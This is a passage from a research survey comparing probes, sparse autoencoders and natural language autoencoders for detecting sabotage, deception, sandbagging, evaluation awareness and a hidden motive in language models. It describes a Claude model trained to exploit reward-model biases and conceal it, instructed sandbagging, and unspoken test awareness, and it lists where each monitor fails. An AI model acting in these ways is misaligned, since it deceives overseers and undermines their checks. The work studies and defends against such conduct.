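where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes were round clouds and the rotation were the only source of loss, a transferred probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation available in the successor, or 82% to 86% for the distilled models. It kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation probably happened at right angles to the probe's weights, where it has no effect on the score.

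The probes ranked requests almost as well after the change of model, but their thresholds didn't work on new data. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe requests in the training collection caught only 19% to 34% in another collection. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, and this rose to 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Anyone who uses a probe on a new model therefore needs to at least recheck its false-positive rate, even if the probe still ranks requests well.

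This result concerns harmful requests and successors trained from the same base model. It may not apply to deception, which depends on what a model believes, and it doesn't cover unrelated models, whose activations may differ in length and share no coordinates. Hollinsworth and colleagues reused their dataset across models rather than a fitted probe. They could do this because the text of each transcript determines its label.

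### Describing activations in words

A researcher has to decide what to look for before using any of these probes. A sparse autoencoder can reveal something unexpected, because a researcher can see which features are active in a puzzling transcript and then read other texts that activate them. But its dictionary contains only concepts common enough in its training data, and someone still has to interpret each feature.

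Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

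E‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²,

where AV is the verbaliser and AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its description leads to a better reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The resulting descriptions accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60% to 80%. The method uses no ground-truth labels for the properties it reports, but the summaries influence what its descriptions mention and how they phrase it.

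The method's main advantage is that the researcher doesn't have to choose a question. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. The method's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user's first language was Russian. So the researchers looked for faulty training examples, and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies in the original language. These examples support the explanation independently of the method.

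The descriptions can also guide interventions. In another test, a system prompt rewarded Claude for giving even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the original activation. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when the researchers changed the activation in a random direction. The result suggests that the description captured something Claude was using, although the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

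### How the descriptions go wrong

The verbaliser's descriptions often contain made-up details. For example, its description of a passage about Korean historical records included a chronicle that didn't appear in the passage. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Removing a true claim from a description tended to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

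Researchers can check a verbaliser's claims about the input text by reading the text, but they can't check its claims about the model's thoughts this way. The verbaliser is a capable language model and might infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this. Not asking the verbaliser a question reduces this risk somewhat, because a question can suggest an answer.

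Researchers can test such claims indirectly, as they have for evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any token indicated that Claude suspected a test. This method found awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude never mentioned being tested. The rate rose when the researchers steered Claude towards thinking it was being tested and generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic.

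The method flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. The percentages are still hard to interpret because each transcript has 50 chances to be flagged, so a false reading for one token in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. The method also missed some cases where Claude openly said it suspected a test, because the sampled tokens usually came from elsewhere in a long reply. The researchers recommend using the rate to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly Claude believes it is being tested.

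### An audit for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether natural language autoencoders help with a full investigation. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with an implanted motive. It had read invented research about biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had then learned to exploit many of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. Another Claude model audited the target and succeeded if it established that the target knew it was exploiting documented biases.

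Auditors using the natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the target's training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same kind of generic text didn't reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive they shared.

The autoencoder gave no advantage when auditors could search the pretraining documents alone, because a simple search found the invented research almost immediately. It also didn't significantly increase the number of habits the auditors found, and a version trained on a later layer didn't reveal the motive. The verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so it had already been trained on the invented research, even though the autoencoder's own training data didn't include it. The researchers had also revised the scoring rules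 to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which may have favoured this method. However, they matched the revised scores to human judgements before applying them to all the reports.

### Probes on autoencoder features and raw activations

Researchers can also fit a supervised probe to the features of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is trained without labels, but researchers need labels to fit the probe and often use them to choose its features too. Tyagi and Heimersheim, for example, selected the 1,024 features whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples.

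*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, tested probes trained on sparse autoencoder features on more than 100 datasets. According to Tyagi and Heimersheim, it found that using more features improved accuracy, with diminishing returns beyond about 512. Dictionaries with more features active at once also tended to work better, while larger dictionaries did slightly worse. These findings suggest that the information a probe needs is often spread over many features, which makes the probe harder to interpret.

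The closest comparison for deception comes from Apollo Research, which tested logistic regression, differences of averages and autoencoder features on the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Bajwa and Poesio report that logistic regression best distinguished deceptive replies from unrelated text, while the methods performed similarly at distinguishing deceptive from honest replies. These results give little reason to replace raw activations with autoencoder features when detecting a behaviour that is already known and labelled.

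Nguyen and colleagues found that autoencoder features had a small advantage over probes in a steering test. They told Llama to sandbag on questions about hazardous knowledge, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their evaluation-awareness probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while steering with the best feature recovered 25%. But a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%, so much of the effect may have come from disrupting the instruction to sandbag. Adding a sentence that suggested real deployment to the prompt recovered 83%.

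### Probes and an unsupervised uncertainty score

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 supervised probes to predict how reliable a model's answers were. They compared the probes with maximum sequence probability (MSP), which rates an answer as more reliable if the model gave it a higher probability. MSP needs no labels, but it isn't a label-free probe because it uses the model's output rather than its activations.

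Each method's score measures how much the average quality of the answers improves when the ones it ranks as least certain are discarded. A score of 1 is as good as discarding the worst answers first, and 0 is no better than discarding at random. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B and a probe on its middle layer, which was the strongest of the purely supervised probes under most shifts with short answers.

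| Data used to train the probe | Probe, short answers | MSP, short answers | Probe, long answers | MSP, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Several other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

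For short answers, the probe was better than MSP only when its training data matched the test data. MSP requires no training, so changing the training data couldn't lower its score. MSP was useless for long answers, perhaps because a correct answer can be worded in many ways and the probability of one wording is a poor guide to whether it is true. The probe was useful for long answers when trained and tested on the same dataset, but lost most of this ability when the datasets differed. Using another language model's judgements as training labels made probes for long answers more robust, so the original labels were part of the problem.

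Linear probes trained separately on each dataset still worked well, so the activations did contain information about correctness. This suggests that the relation between activations and correctness changes from one dataset to another. A label-free method could face the same problem if it relied on a direction found in only one kind of text.

### Directions instead of positions

None of these detectors measures where an activation lies along a representation manifold. The linear probes measure how far an activation lies along one direction. The axial and EFC probes can use more complicated patterns, but they return a single score for how likely a falsehood is. The studies don't examine whether the activations form a curve. Natural language autoencoders might pick up information stored along a curve, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that these autoencoders can't reveal the geometry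 of a representation.

Some behaviours might be better described by a position along a curve than by one of two classes. A model could be more or less confident that it is being tested, and the stakes of a conversation can vary continuously. Researchers would need examples with graded values to find out whether the model represents either quantity as a curve. They would also need to check whether the model uses any curve they find, because a direction that detects a behaviour need not control it. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests, logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high stakes in new data, while differences of averages were better at steering the model's judgements about them.

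None of these studies tested a natural language autoencoder against a supervised probe on the same labelled examples of deception, sabotage or evaluation awareness, and none tested CCS on the sabotage tasks. The table therefore lists each method's results separately and doesn't rank the methods.

| Behaviour | Kind of probe | Labels used | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by agents | Supervised, several layers | About 153,000 transcripts marked true or false | AUROC of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | False alarms on long runs without a specific question |
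| Denial of a hidden goal | Supervised, several layers and tokens | The same transcripts | AUROC of 0.904 to 0.997 on five of eight models (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | 0.63 on one model, and few detections when another persona is active |
| Deception | Supervised, linear | Facts after honest or deceptive instructions | AUROC of 0.992 with identical replies (Bajwa and Poesio) | 0.706 when the replies differ and the background doesn't |
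| High stakes | Supervised, linear | Artificial low- and high-stakes prompts | AUROC of 0.774 on real conversations (Bajwa and Poesio) | A fall of at least 0.20 from the training data |
| Sycophancy | Supervised, linear | Sycophantic and candid replies | AUROC of 0.879 on arithmetic (Bajwa and Poesio) | May mostly detect agreement |
| Sandbagging | Supervised, linear | Honest and dishonest statements | Flagged one of two sandbagging models (Taylor and colleagues) | No usable signal on the other, and false alarms on benign models |
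| Evaluation awareness | Supervised, linear | Contrasting test and deployment contexts | AUROC of up to 0.829 (Nguyen and colleagues) | Confuses benchmark-style questions with tests |
| Evaluation awareness | Natural language autoencoder | None for awareness | Rates change as expected when prompts or activations change (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Not calibrated, and misses some openly stated suspicion |
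| Harmful requests | Supervised, linear | 450 safe and unsafe prompts | AUROC almost unchanged on successor models (Tsatsos) | Flags 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming requests on base models |
| Unreliable answers | Supervised, mostly middle or top layers | Scores for answer quality | 0.63 on short answers from the training dataset, where 1 is perfect (Stacey and colleagues) | Usually worse than MSP on short answers from other datasets |
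| An unanticipated motive | Natural language autoencoder | None for the motive | Auditors found the motive without training data (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Invents details, and depends on the layer |
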